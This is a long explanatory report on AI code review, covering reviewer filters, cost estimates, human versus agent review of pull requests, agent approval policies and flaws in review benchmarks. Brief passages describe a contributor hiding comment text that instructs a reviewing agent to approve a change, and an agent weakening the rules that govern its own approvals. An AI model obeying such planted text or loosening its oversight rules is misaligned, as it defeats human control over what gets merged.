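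Cynthia and colleagues found that intentional design was the most common reason for leaving a comment unresolved, with 112 of the 470 discussions, ahead of incorrect suggestions with 67. Lin and colleagues' largest group was problems that did not exist, but much of the difference comes from how the two studies categorized comments. The 112 include 37 cases in which the code was already behaving as intended, which Lin and colleagues would probably have called false alarms. Moving those cases would give 104 incorrect suggestions and 75 deliberate choices. Relevance is a problem for whole pull requests too, and was the most common reason for rejecting agents' fixes in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which examined 306 of them.

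### Learning from past reactions

If rejections follow patterns, a program could hide comments that developers are likely to reject. Lin and colleagues tested this using only the comment and the diff. GPT-5.1, with no training on past reactions, identified at most 15% of the rejected comments. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, identified 87% of them after training on about 30,000 earlier comments and replies, and 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected.

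Those figures look good until one works out what the filter would hide. If 56 of every 100 comments would be rejected, as in the full data, the results would be roughly these:

| | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that developers would reject | 49 | 7 |
| Comments that developers would accept or discuss | 23 | 21 |

About three quarters of the remaining comments would be welcome, up from 44%. But the filter would also hide about half of the comments developers wanted. Its F1 of 0.76 is only slightly better than the 0.72 it would get by hiding every comment.

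Teams also use past reactions in simpler ways. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 25% of developers reported adding human feedback from earlier reviews to the AI reviewer's instructions or background material. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, which sorts its findings by severity and puts correctness, security and performance ahead of style because human reviewers consistently act on the first three. Its benchmark compares Spotlight's findings with human reviewers' comments, so it gives no credit for a useful finding that humans tended to overlook.

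A filter that hides warnings resembling past false ones may also hide a rare but serious one. For example, if a team rejects nine comments about missing permission checks because another part of the system performs those checks, the filter might hide a tenth comment that is correct. Ranking findings instead of hiding them reduces this risk, provided someone reads the whole list.

A filter may also keep applying a decision after the reason for it is gone. The developer of the election software did not want error handling in a prototype. If a filter treats that reply as a general dislike of error handling, it will keep hiding comments about it after the software is in use. Storing the reason with the rejection, for example "no error handling until the first release", would let a reviewing agent check whether the condition still holds.

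The filter's results also depend on whose reactions it uses. In Cynthia and colleagues' sample of unresolved comments, the most active developers cited intentional design in 29% of discussions, and less active ones in 17%. The less active developers accepted the advice more often (32% against 19%). They may have received better comments, or they may not have known which parts of the code were deliberate. A filter trained mostly on their replies could keep showing complaints about choices the project's main developers made on purpose.

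Once a filter hides a type of comment, developers can't react to it, so their reactions provide no new evidence that the filter was wrong. A team could show a small random sample of the hidden comments and have someone who knows the code check them. It could also exempt comments about possible security flaws and data loss from the filter, though this would cause more false alarms.

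## When does a model's review save more than it costs, and what is left to people?

A model that finds most defects can still waste money on changes that rarely contain any, and a mediocre one can pay for itself on code that handles refunds. A team can estimate the value of adding a model's review to a change like this:

value = (defect rate × extra share caught × cost of an escaped defect) − time spent on findings − price of the run

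The defect rate is the chance that a change still contains a defect after passing the automatic checks. The extra share caught is the share of those defects that the team fixes only because of the model's review. It is usually lower than recall, because it excludes bugs that a colleague would have spotted anyway and findings that the developer ignores. The closest published figure to this share comes from CRBugBench, in which Claude Opus 5 identified 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. The cost of an escaped defect includes the repairs, support calls, lost sales and any other losses that follow once it reaches users. Time spent on findings includes time spent reading incorrect ones.

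The table compares two changes to the online shop: a small layout change to the order page and a large rewrite of the code that calculates refunds. It uses invented defect rates and costs, and values a developer's time at $90 an hour. The numbers of findings are averages from Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* for changes under 50 lines and over 1,000 lines, and the prices are typical of that product.

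| | Page layout | Refund calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Defect rate | 4% | 10% |
| Extra share caught | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of an escaped defect | $150 | $10,000 |
| Expected saving | $3.00 | $500.00 |
| Time spent on findings | 0.5 findings × 5 minutes = $3.75 | 7.5 findings × 10 minutes = $112.50 |
| Price of the run | $15.00 | $25.00 |
| Value of the review | −$15.75 | +$362.50 |

The layout review would lose money even if running the model were free, because reading the findings costs more than the review is expected to save. The refund review would recover its cost if the model caught 14% of the defects that would otherwise escape.

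The cost of a defect that review misses is the hardest part to estimate, and it may often be close to zero. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) had Claude models turn 12 reviewers' past comments into 57 checks and apply them to about 500 pull requests that one team had merged over six weeks. The checks found roughly 700 issues, 71% of which neither people nor review bots had raised. Claude then looked for later fixes to the code behind 345 of the missed issues. A later fix touched the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected if those lines were fixed as often as other new code in the same pull requests.

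The follow-up lasted 42 days at most, so it would miss problems that take longer to appear, such as a structure that makes later changes harder. Many of the issues also concerned style or missing tests, which don't break anything by themselves. And six weeks of one team's work may not include a rare failure that does more harm than all the others combined.

### When few submissions are faulty

The defect rate also affects how much a team should ask of the reviewer. In Farrag's study of short programs, asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false rejection rate from 3.7% to 5.9%. The models caught about 99% of the planted bugs with or without this request, and 93.1% of their fixes worked. Applied to 100 submissions, those rates give:

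| | 10 faulty programs | 1 faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Extra false rejections from asking for a fix | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Working fixes for faulty programs | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| All false rejections when asking for a fix | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Fixes that would break a correct program | 1.5 | 1.7 |

If 10 of 100 submitted programs are faulty, the team gets more than four working fixes for each extra false rejection, but if only one is faulty, extra false rejections outnumber working fixes by more than two to one. If a false rejection wastes as much time as a working fix saves, asking the model for fixes is worthwhile only when more than about 2.3% of submissions are faulty.

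The last row matters if developers or coding agents apply every fix without checking it. They would repair far more programs than they broke if 10 were faulty, but would probably break more than they repaired if only one was. This row's estimate is rough because the share of such fixes that fail could be between 14% and 44%. The threshold would also be higher for real pull requests if false rejections are more common there, as they were in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

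### What a run costs

As of August 2026, Anthropic's Code Review cost $15 to $25 per review, depending on the size of the change and how thoroughly the agents checked their findings, according to Codacy's *AI Code Review Cost Per Pull Request*. CodeAnt AI, a competitor, offers unlimited reviews for $24 per user per month, according to Sood's *Anthropic Claude Code Review* on CodeAnt AI's own site. For a developer who opens 20 pull requests a month, this is $1.20 per review, compared with about $20 for Anthropic's. Under a flat rate an extra review costs nothing, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the time spent on its findings.

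GitHub Copilot's reviews have no fixed price. Since June 2026 they have used both AI credits and minutes of server time. Three of the five vendors in Codacy's *AI code review · billing model comparison* changed how they bill between April and June, so prices may also change quickly.

A team choosing a more expensive model should consider only the additional defects it catches. Thorelli and Al-Hossami found that GPT-6 Astra caught 2.3 percentage points more of the labelled bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol, at a higher price. By the shop's figures, that improvement is worth at most 14 cents on the layout change and $23 on the refund change.

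The number of review rounds can affect cost more than the choice of model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. At $15 a round, a customer would have paid at least $750. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by the developer paddo, Anthropic's Claude Code team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

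### Time saved and failures avoided

Models respond much faster than people. Anthropic says its average review takes about 20 minutes, while Monperrus writes that code authors routinely wait more than 24 hours for a colleague's comments. But a faster first response doesn't necessarily mean less work or an earlier merge. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI reviewers reduced manual effort but could also add comments without shortening the review.

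The best-known figures on failures come from *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), which reports that the team's merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share it had to revert (undo after merging) fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, there would have been 20% more reverts.

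The figures also don't isolate the effect of model review. The team's process includes tests, a separate security review and gradual releases, and any of these could have contributed, as could better code from newer models.

Comparisons between AI-approved and human-approved changes have a different problem, which is that the two groups may not be equally risky. ZURB, a design company, reports in its newsletter that the software firm Intercom ships AI-approved changes five times faster than human-approved ones and reverts fewer of them. According to the newsletter, a risk score decides who reviews, so the AI-approved changes were probably safer to begin with. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* cites a company whose outages had all followed changes approved by people, but if people approved every change there, this had to be true however good their reviews were.

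### Who reviews agents' code?

Duma and colleagues examined the same 33,596 agent-written pull requests from 2025 that Watanabe and colleagues studied. They found that 61% had no review. Of those with a review, AI alone reviewed 59%, people alone 10%, and both 31%. So AI was the only reviewer for about 23% of all pull requests.

This doesn't mean that people ignore agents' work more than each other's. When Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects, the difference was much smaller:

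| Who reviewed it | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| AI and people | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People reviewed about 30% of the agent-written pull requests and about 30% of the human-written ones. About 26% of their comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as asking it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human-written changes. The remaining comments included one-word approvals and thanks as well as real criticism.

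Human review of agents' changes seems to have become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. But in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

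When the author has not checked a change properly, the reviewer has more work to do. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when a change arrives without a reason, evidence that it works or someone to maintain it. They cite Zhong and colleagues' finding that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Some projects now try to return this work to contributors. Another study they cite found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

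### What can merge without a person?

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced three agents on 23 November. Code Review looks for problems. PR Steward, in beta, responds to comments, failing checks and merge conflicts, but Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals, also in beta, can approve a change without a person if the team's policy allows it.

The team writes that policy as a file in its repository. According to Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, the policy can sort changes by description as well as by location, set how many people must approve each kind, and specify whether the author counts as one of them. The shop could let Claude approve changes to page layout but require two people to approve changes to refunds. Anthropic suggests starting in an observe mode, where the agent posts its decisions but approves nothing, so the team can compare them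 with its own reviewers' decisions.

An agent that could change these rules could also weaken them. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes the related `/ship` command, which does not commit pending edits to files that contain instructions for agents or reviewers, so a developer has to commit them.

*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. A classifier rates the risk of each change, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code, including billing and the automatic updater, always need a person's approval. Wang says the goal is for most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author.

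Much of the interest in this approach comes from the number of changes to review. In Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, developers and agents merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. If people spent ten minutes reviewing each change, 30,000 changes a day would occupy 625 reviewers for eight hours a day.

### Should human review end?

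Monperrus argues that agents can now meet every goal of code review at a lower cost, and that making people review agents' code is a dead end. Reviewing takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and agents add more code than people can read. Checking it properly takes too much effort, so reviewers approve changes that look plausible. Monperrus proposes that independent agents review most changes, and that people review only high-risk code, new architecture, regulated systems and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen.

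We can test part of this argument by adding a human reviewer after the model in the formula above. In Spadini and colleagues' experiment, people found about 30% of planted bugs, and in CRBugBench, Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught. Together, these results suggest that the human reviewer would catch about 6% of all defects after the model had missed them. That makes the human review worth 36 cents for the shop's layout change, or less than 15 seconds of a developer's time, and $60 for the refund change, or 40 minutes. These figures are rough because the two studies used different code, but they support Monperrus's argument for routine changes and human review for risky ones.

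This calculation counts only defects, which models are comparatively good at finding. Monperrus's exception for changes that depend on unseen requirements may cover a large share of real work, since many requests omit some requirements. The paper also overstates how dependable agents are by calling their reviews instantaneous and deterministic. Anthropic's reviews take 20 minutes on average, and models often give different advice when they review the same code twice.

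Agents also introduce a risk that human reviewers don't. A malicious contributor can hide text in a code comment that instructs the reviewing agent to approve the change. Monperrus acknowledges that no complete defence exists. The risk matters most in open-source projects, where anyone can submit code.

### Should people judge only intent and design?

Under a less radical proposal, models search for defects and people decide whether a change is the right one. Anthropic's training material recommends that people focus on whether the change achieves the plan's purpose and whether its risk is acceptable. This division of work fits the evidence that models are better at finding defects than at recognising unwritten requirements or design trade-offs.

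But human reviewers don't handle these questions reliably either. In Cate's audit, people raised 43% of the issues that required judgement, such as concurrency problems, and people and bots together raised 75%. People may have left some issues out because a bot had already raised them. The 75% is probably too high, because the checks came from the same reviewers' comments and the agents could see what the reviewers had said. Still, bots clearly helped find some of the issues that required judgement.

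For this division of work to help, questions about intent must also reach the person who asked for the feature, but many teams send the pull request to whichever developer is free.

### Should authors run the review first?

In *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, Bakker (2026) argues that developers should use an agent to find and fix bugs before opening a pull request. They should then use the description to ask colleagues about particular decisions, such as the name of a new public interface or a changed default value. If they have no questions and the team has enough trust and automatic checks, they can merge the change without further review.

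This reduces the time spent on findings, because the author already knows the code and can dismiss a wrong finding faster than a colleague could. In the layout example, cutting that time from five minutes to one would turn a free review's 75-cent loss into a $2.25 gain. The author can also adjust how much the model reports. Osmani explains that Claude Code's lowest effort setting shows only the highest-confidence findings, while higher settings add less certain ones.

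However, authors can ask only about decisions they know they have made. The shop's developer called the payment provider directly without knowing that the payments module existed, so the description would not have mentioned it, though a colleague might have noticed. Bakker suggests using software to flag risky changes such as new public interfaces. This would catch some of these cases, but the payments rule would need its own check.

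### Responsibility and shared knowledge

If a change harms customers, somebody has to answer for it, and a model can't. Monperrus accepts that regulated code needs a named person, but would let other changes rely on the controls used for any automatic check. Requiring a second person's approval does not solve the problem if that person approves without reading. It may be better to make the author responsible for the change after the merge, as the Claude Code team does under the rule "You land it, you own it". Respondents in Rahman and colleagues' study also wanted someone to own a change after it merged.

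What people learn from reviewing is harder to replace. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, observes that teams used to learn how a system fitted together by reading each other's changes, mostly without planning to. Monperrus replies that agents can write explanations whenever someone needs them, but admits that teams may lose informal conversations and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead.

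Explanations on demand work when developers know what to ask, but the shop's developer had no reason to ask about a payments module. They might have come across it by chance while reading a colleague's earlier change to the returns page. If people stop reading changes, fewer of them may learn the system well enough to judge its design, a task most proposals leave to people. Agarwal and colleagues found many practitioners worried about this loss of understanding, but they studied blog posts and Reddit discussions, which don't measure how much understanding teams have lost.

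### When similar models write and review the code

A model may miss a bug in review for the same reason that it wrote the bug. paddo criticises the Claude Code team for relying entirely on Claude, including for the agents that vote on one another's findings. In paddo's own projects, models from other companies reviewed changes that Claude had already reviewed. They found at least one confirmed bug in 45 of 51 reviews and a serious one in 29. One of the serious bugs made the program count a refund twice after a timeout. About a quarter of the models' findings were wrong.

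These figures show that a second review can be useful, but not that it must come from a different model. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found them. Developers had added code to some changes between Claude's review and the later one. Claude also decided which of the other models' findings were correct. Most importantly, paddo did not have Claude review the same changes again for comparison. In CRBugBench, which included that comparison, merging reviews from different models was no better than merging several from one model.

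That result is inconclusive because most of CRBugBench's bugs probably came from people. An experiment could have several models write code, then compare how often each one misses its own bugs with how often it misses the others'. Monperrus suggests requiring several different agents to agree before a change merges. This would reduce false acceptance, but one mistaken agent could block a correct change.

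### How teams divide the work

Many teams now decide how much review a change needs based on its risk. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* recommends light or automated review for experimental code and mandatory human review for the most critical systems, with attention to security, performance and data. According to Rewind, the company Rootly used to insist on small pull requests but now considers how much a failure would affect and how easily the team could undo it. Review tools make it easier to automate this choice. GitHub announced in October, in *Copilot code review* (2026), that teams can set the effort level for each review, so a script could request a deeper one whenever a change touches payments.

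Risk determines how much attention a change gets, while the type of judgement determines who should give it. The shop might combine the two like this:

| Judgement | Layout change | Refund change |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code work? | Tests, and a quick model review by the author | Tests, a deep model review, and a developer who knows the payments code |
| Does it meet the written request? | The author, with a model checking each requirement | A model first, then a person who compares the tests with the request |
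| Is it what people wanted? | The author asks if the request is unclear | The person responsible for refunds confirms the behaviour |
| Does it fit the system? | Automatic checks of written rules | A script checks for direct calls to the provider, and a person reviews new design choices |
| Is the problem worth fixing? | The author decides | The owner of the payments module decides and records why |

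The arrangement depends on sorting changes correctly, but a dangerous change can look harmless. In one of Anthropic's examples, a one-line change to a live service seemed routine but would have broken its login system. Code Review caught it, but a team that skipped model review for small changes would have had to rely on its tests or a colleague's quick look. The shop could run a cheap model review on every change for signs of hidden risk, and have an experienced developer check a random sample of the changes marked safe.

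## How can these limits be measured?

A team can divide reviews by type of judgement, as the shop does, only if it knows how well its reviewer makes each type. Published scores rarely show this because most combine several judgements into one number. That number also depends on where the known problems came from, what counts as finding one, and who decides.

### Where the known problems come from

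| Source | Advantage | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs that people or models inject | The makers know exactly what they broke | The bugs may be unusually easy, and the original code may contain others |
| Bugs that a later fix repaired | The bugs are real, and somebody cared enough to fix them | The trace may lead to the wrong change, and bugs that nobody has found don't count |
| Past comments by human reviewers | They cover design and style as well as bugs | Reviewers miss a lot, and many comments are questions or preferences |

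Models did much better on injected bugs than on real ones in Kumar and colleagues' test, but injected bugs can also make a reviewer look worse. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a model planted 150 errors in 30 samples, and any finding that didn't match one of them counted as a false positive. If a reviewer reported a genuine defect in the original material, that therefore lowered its precision.

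Bug lists built from later fixes have a similar gap. *PROBE* (2026) concludes that coding agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix, so a correct finding may not match anything on such a list. The paper also checks the list itself by having a model look for evidence that each recorded bug is a mistake. The model is not allowed to cite the fix's own commit message, issue or pull request.

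LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, tried using its own reviewers' comments as an answer key. Many were minor remarks or questions, so the company kept only those that identified a specific problem introduced by the change. Naik, Alenius and colleagues point out in *CRScore* that even a good comment is only one of many valid reviews of a diff.

### A correct comment can count as a false alarm

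Suppose a benchmark includes the shop's original `cancel_order`, and the only reference finding for it is a past reviewer's complaint about the store credit. Reviewer A reports the store credit, the missing null check and the direct call to the payment provider. Reviewer B reports only the store credit.

| | Store credit is the only known problem | All three problems are on the list |
|---|---|---|
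| Reviewer A | Precision 33%, recall 100%, F1 0.50 | Precision 100%, recall 100%, F1 1.00 |
| Reviewer B | Precision 100%, recall 100%, F1 1.00 | Precision 100%, recall 33%, F1 0.50 |

With the short list, two of A's three correct findings count as false alarms, so B ranks higher. Completing the list puts A ahead, although neither review has changed.

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this gap can be. It used 200 pull requests from 50 popular projects, in which human reviewers had raised 391 confirmed problems. Six models then reviewed the same changes, and 80 engineers checked the models' comments and confirmed another 1,114 problems, increasing the total by 285% to 1,505. A reviewer that reported all 1,505 problems and nothing else would have had 26% precision against the original list.

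The longer list is probably still incomplete. Of its problems, 1,027 were each raised by only one of the six models, so a seventh model might well have added more. The models rediscovered only 31 of the 391 problems that people had raised. These figures may understate the overlap, though. When five of the same models were later tested, their recall rates added up to 182%, so they must often have matched the same problems. All five had contributed to the list, which gives them an advantage over any model that had not.

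*AACR-Bench* also tests whether models review better when they see more of the repository. In the basic set-up, a model sees one piece of the diff at a time, with the pull request's title and description. Two others add three related pieces of code, which one set-up chooses by matching keywords and the other by similarity of meaning. In the fourth, the model works as an agent in Claude Code and chooses what to read.

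Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude that the best way to find related code depends on the model. They report that keyword search cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 by 31% and greatly helped DeepSeek V3.2. But the paper appears to attach its keyword results to the wrong models. Sonnet's recall with keyword search is 35.8% in the main results, but the breakdown by type of problem implies 43.6%, which is GPT-5.2's figure in the main results. The other four models' figures are mismatched in the same way. With the labels corrected, neither kind of search changes any model's F1 by more than one point.

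The agent set-up affected models differently. Sonnet's precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, while its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. GPT-5.2's precision rose only from 7.0% to 9.9%, while its recall fell from 47.1% to 3.0%. Claude Code may suit Anthropic's own model better. The basic set-up also encourages excessive commenting by asking for a separate review of each piece of the diff, and Sonnet's figures in that set-up imply about 37 comments per pull request.

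*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) does not report precision, because a comment that matches no reference may still be valid. This avoids penalizing reviewers for finding problems missing from the references, but readers cannot tell a thorough reviewer from one that flags everything.

### Deciding what counts as a match

Older benchmarks compared the wording of a model's comment with that of a human reviewer's, so a correct comment could score badly if it was phrased differently. In an example from *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, a human reviewer and Codex both warned that a function checking keyboard layouts would crash on the input `[1]`. The pair scored 0 out of 100 on BLEU, a common measure of shared phrases. Matching comments by location has the opposite fault, because it gives credit for a wrong diagnosis on the right line.

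A model used as a judge can compare meanings, but how closely it agrees with developers depends on the question it is given. *From Static to Dynamic* compared several measures with the judgements of four senior developers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Word overlap reached 0.21 to 0.27. Models that gave each comment a general quality score reached 0.55 to 0.60, and models that decided whether a comment identified a particular known defect reached 0.67 to 0.73.

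Some judges do even better on narrow questions. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model that matched findings to known vulnerabilities agreed with two security researchers in 48 of 50 cases. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which scores software specifications against detailed criteria, a model judge agreed with a person 89.9% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (89.6%). Judging whether a comment is useful is much less reliable, as the conflicting ratings in *CR-Bench-v2* showed.

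A judge with high agreement can still be seriously biased. Both of the judge's errors on the 50 vulnerability findings were real matches that it rejected. If only ten of the 50 had been real matches, the judge would have missed a fifth of them, and every reviewer's measured recall would have been too low. Anyone checking a judge should therefore examine its acceptances and rejections separately.

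### Turning comments into tests

*Code Review Agent Benchmark*, or c-CRAB, tests the code that an agent revises after reading the review, instead of comparing comments. The wording of the review therefore matters only if it misleads the agent.

Only 234 of the 1,313 comments were suitable. A filter for specific, checkable problems left 595, and a model could write a working test for 481 of those. The coding agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, then had to pass each test with the original human comment as its guide, which it did for 234.

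This last step gives human reviewers a score of 100% by construction, because the benchmark discards every human comment that didn't lead to a passing test. The four review tools' overall scores of 20% to 32% therefore don't show how far the tools are behind people. A fairer comparison would have a second human reviewer examine the same changes without seeing the first one's comments. The published results also don't include a run in which the agent revised the code without a review, so some of the passes may be due to the agent alone.

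Between them, the four tools passed 97 of the 234 tests. But when two of the researchers inspected 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests, they judged 84% useful. Many comments that earned no credit were probably valid but about problems the tests didn't cover.

The method misses much of what matters about design. If a reviewer asked whether the shop prefers immediate refunds or simpler accounts, the filter would remove the question because no test can check it. If the reviewer asked the developer to use the payments module, a test could check for that call, but it would reject a direct call with proper logging even if the accountants were equally happy with it. A reviewer that explained both options and left the choice to the team would get no credit unless the coding agent happened to pick the one the test checks for.

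The tools commented on design, documentation and maintainability much less often than people did, and they passed only 8% to 27% of the maintainability tests. These pass rates are poor evidence about architectural fit because some of the tests accept only one solution.

### Reviews with several rounds

Most benchmarks score a single review, but a reviewer may have to review the same pull request several times. MCR-Bench, the benchmark in *From Static to Dynamic*, has 2,269 tasks with an average of 3.8 rounds each. In each round, the model must list the defects and label each one as new, open, resolved or reopened. In the shop, the missing null check would be new in the first round, open if the developer corrected only the refund, and resolved once the developer added the check.

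Models often lost track of which defects the developer had fixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right label to 80% of the defects it had correctly identified, while Qwen3 Max did so for 44%. The most common labelling error was to call a resolved defect new. About a third of all false alarms were problems the developer had already fixed. Haiku's F1 fell from 0.65 in the second round to 0.48 in the seventh, though GPT-5.2 showed no steady decline.

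These scores aren't comparable with those for a first review, because the model sees the earlier discussion, which may name the defect. The best F1 of 0.55 therefore measures how well a model reads and remembers that discussion as well as how well it finds defects. The benchmark may also favour clear cases, because a model annotated every task three times and the researchers kept only tasks with the same result each time. Developers then checked the tasks that remained.

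MCR-Bench excludes pull requests that were later found to have introduced bugs. This makes the answer key cleaner, but it removes many of the defects that human reviewers missed. A high score would therefore show that a model agrees with careful reviewers, but would not show that it can find defects they overlook.

### Counting what developers change

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Martian, a company that doesn't sell a review tool. The benchmark takes its answer key from developers' behaviour and has two parts. The offline part runs every tool on the same 50 pull requests and scores it against 136 problems labelled by experts. The online part collects public pull requests every day after review bots have commented on them, and has covered more than 500,000.

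For each of these, GPT-5 nano lists the bot's suggestions and the problems that the developer then addressed, and matches the two lists. Suppose a bot makes four suggestions about the shop's code, and the developer follows two of them and also fixes two other problems. Precision is 2 of 4 suggestions, and recall is 2 of 4 fixed problems. The direct call to the payment provider doesn't affect either figure if nobody notices it.

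Online recall is the share of addressed problems that the bot raised, so it leaves out problems that nobody addressed. Online precision is a kind of adoption rate, so it falls when a developer ignores a correct suggestion. CodeAnt AI goes too far in calling all ignored comments "noise".

A review that gets no response is especially hard to interpret. More than half of the pull requests had no human activity after the bot's review, so the researchers excluded them. After this and their other filters, about 41% of the data remained.

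The order of the tools depends on the measure. These were the leaders among 15 tools between 21 March and 20 April 2026:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Cubic (75.5%) | Greptile (72.6%) | Cursor (68.6%) |
| F1 | Cubic (57.6%) | Qodo (53.0%) | Gemini (52.8%) |
| Recall | CodeRabbit (49.9%) | Qodo (47.2%) | Cubic (46.6%) |

The benchmark's online and offline parts rank tools similarly only on precision. Across 11 tools, the correlation between the two precision rankings was 0.69, where 1 would mean an identical order. With so few tools, the true value could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.94. For F1 the correlation was −0.05, so a tool's overall rank in one part did not predict its rank in the other. Martian's results are therefore better evidence about which tools make comments worth reading than about which find the most problems.

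The offline list also has gaps. The researchers found 41 concerns that weren't on it, each raised independently by at least three tools. Some may be mistakes that the tools share, but if most are real, adding them would make the list nearly a third longer. The list also includes six problems that none of the 20 tools caught.

The online part is good at detecting when a product changes. It showed eight sudden shifts in tools' scores, and five coincided with updates the vendors had announced. The offline score moved in the same direction in all five cases that had offline runs from before and after the shift. However, Martian has ties to some of the companies it ranks. One of the paper's authors works at Greptile and another at Augment, and the offline list builds on both companies' data.

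### Why vendors' benchmarks disagree

In *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, Jai (2026) surveyed the tests that review companies had published by February 2026. Each test ranked its publisher first. Jai discloses working for DeepSource, a vendor with its own benchmark. The table shows how five of the tests differ.

| Publisher | Known problems | Publisher's own score |
|---|---|---|
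| Greptile | 50 past bugs, one per pull request | 82% found |
| Augment | Greptile's pull requests, with more problems added | F1 of 59% |
| Qodo | 580 problems injected into 100 pull requests | F1 of 60.1% |
| Macroscope | 118 bugs from 45 projects | 48% found |
| Entelligence | 67 bugs from the same five projects as Greptile's | F1 of 47.2% |

The scores aren't comparable. Greptile's test doesn't count false alarms, so a tool could reach 82% while making many useless comments. Macroscope's winning 48% may be lower because the bugs were harder, rather than because the product is weaker.

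When Augment tested Greptile on the same five projects, Greptile scored 45% rather than 82%. Chance can't explain that difference, because finding 41 bugs out of 50 gives a range of roughly 69% to 90%. Augment's longer list of problems could explain much of it. If Augment had added 50 problems and Greptile had found only four of them, its recall would have fallen from 82% to 45% with no change in the tool. The products, the matching rules and the measure behind the score may also have differed.

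A vendor can favour its own product without intending to, because it chooses the problems it considers important, and those are probably the ones it built the product to find. For its benchmark, Qodo added a file of coding rules to each repository and injected violations of good practice as well as bugs. That is a reasonable test of how well a reviewer follows written rules, but it suits a product designed around them. Vendors may also be less likely to publish tests they lose.

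Tuning a reviewer on test cases creates another bias. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* describes how CodeRabbit adjusted its use of GPT-5.1 after examining failures on 25 difficult pull requests. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but those cases can no longer give an unbiased estimate of its performance.

More than one vendor can claim first place on the same outside benchmark. CodeRabbit highlights its first place in Martian's online results, while Baz reports that it ranks first in precision. Both claims can be true, because they may refer to different measures, dates or parts of the benchmark.

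A product's score also doesn't measure the model inside it. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues ran a simple multi-agent reviewer with three combinations of models, and each combination found 48 of the 136 offline problems, though not the same 48. In a single-pass reviewer, recall varied by 15 points across four model families.

### A test on a team's own history

A team choosing a model to review its code can learn more by testing candidates on its own past changes than by relying on public benchmarks. It can score each model separately on finding defects, checking intent and judging architectural fit. Private code is also less likely to be in a model's training data.

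| What the test measures | Cases | A reviewer succeeds if it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | Changes that introduced a bug | explains the bug that a later fix repaired | Published method |
| Requirement conformance | The same diff with a matching request and a subtly altered one | accepts the matching version and rejects the altered one for the right reason | Inferred from tests that alter the program |
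| Architectural fit | Past design disputes, with the later discussion hidden | raises the choice that reviewers went on to discuss | Published method, with inferred additions |
| False alarms | Changes with no known fault | makes no claim that people judge to be wrong | Partly published, partly inferred |

To measure how well the reviewer finds defects, the team can trace past bug fixes to the changes that caused the bugs, as *CR-Bench* and CRBugBench do, and have somebody check each trace. The reviewer should get the repository as it stood when the change was made, without later commits or comments. This test can include only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it is a poor measure of how well the reviewer catches bugs that could cause rare failures but haven't yet.

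A test of conformance can start with a change that does what the request asked, then alter the request so that the code breaks it in one detail. For example, the shop's corrected code refunds the full amount to the customer's card, so the altered request could say that the shop keeps a $2 cancellation fee. The reviewer checks the code against each version of the request in a separate session and scores a point only if both verdicts are right. A reviewer that rejects everything would get half of the verdicts right but score no points. One that guesses at random would score on about a quarter of the pairs.

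Published tests such as Farrag's keep the requirement and alter the program. Altering the requirement instead is untested, but it has the advantage that nothing in the code can reveal the answer. The team should remove any description or test that reveals the original request, and confirm that the code meets the matching version of the requirement, since Farrag's audit found many faulty programs labelled "correct". A third version of the requirement could omit the sentence about refunds, to test whether the reviewer asks what the team wants instead of guessing.

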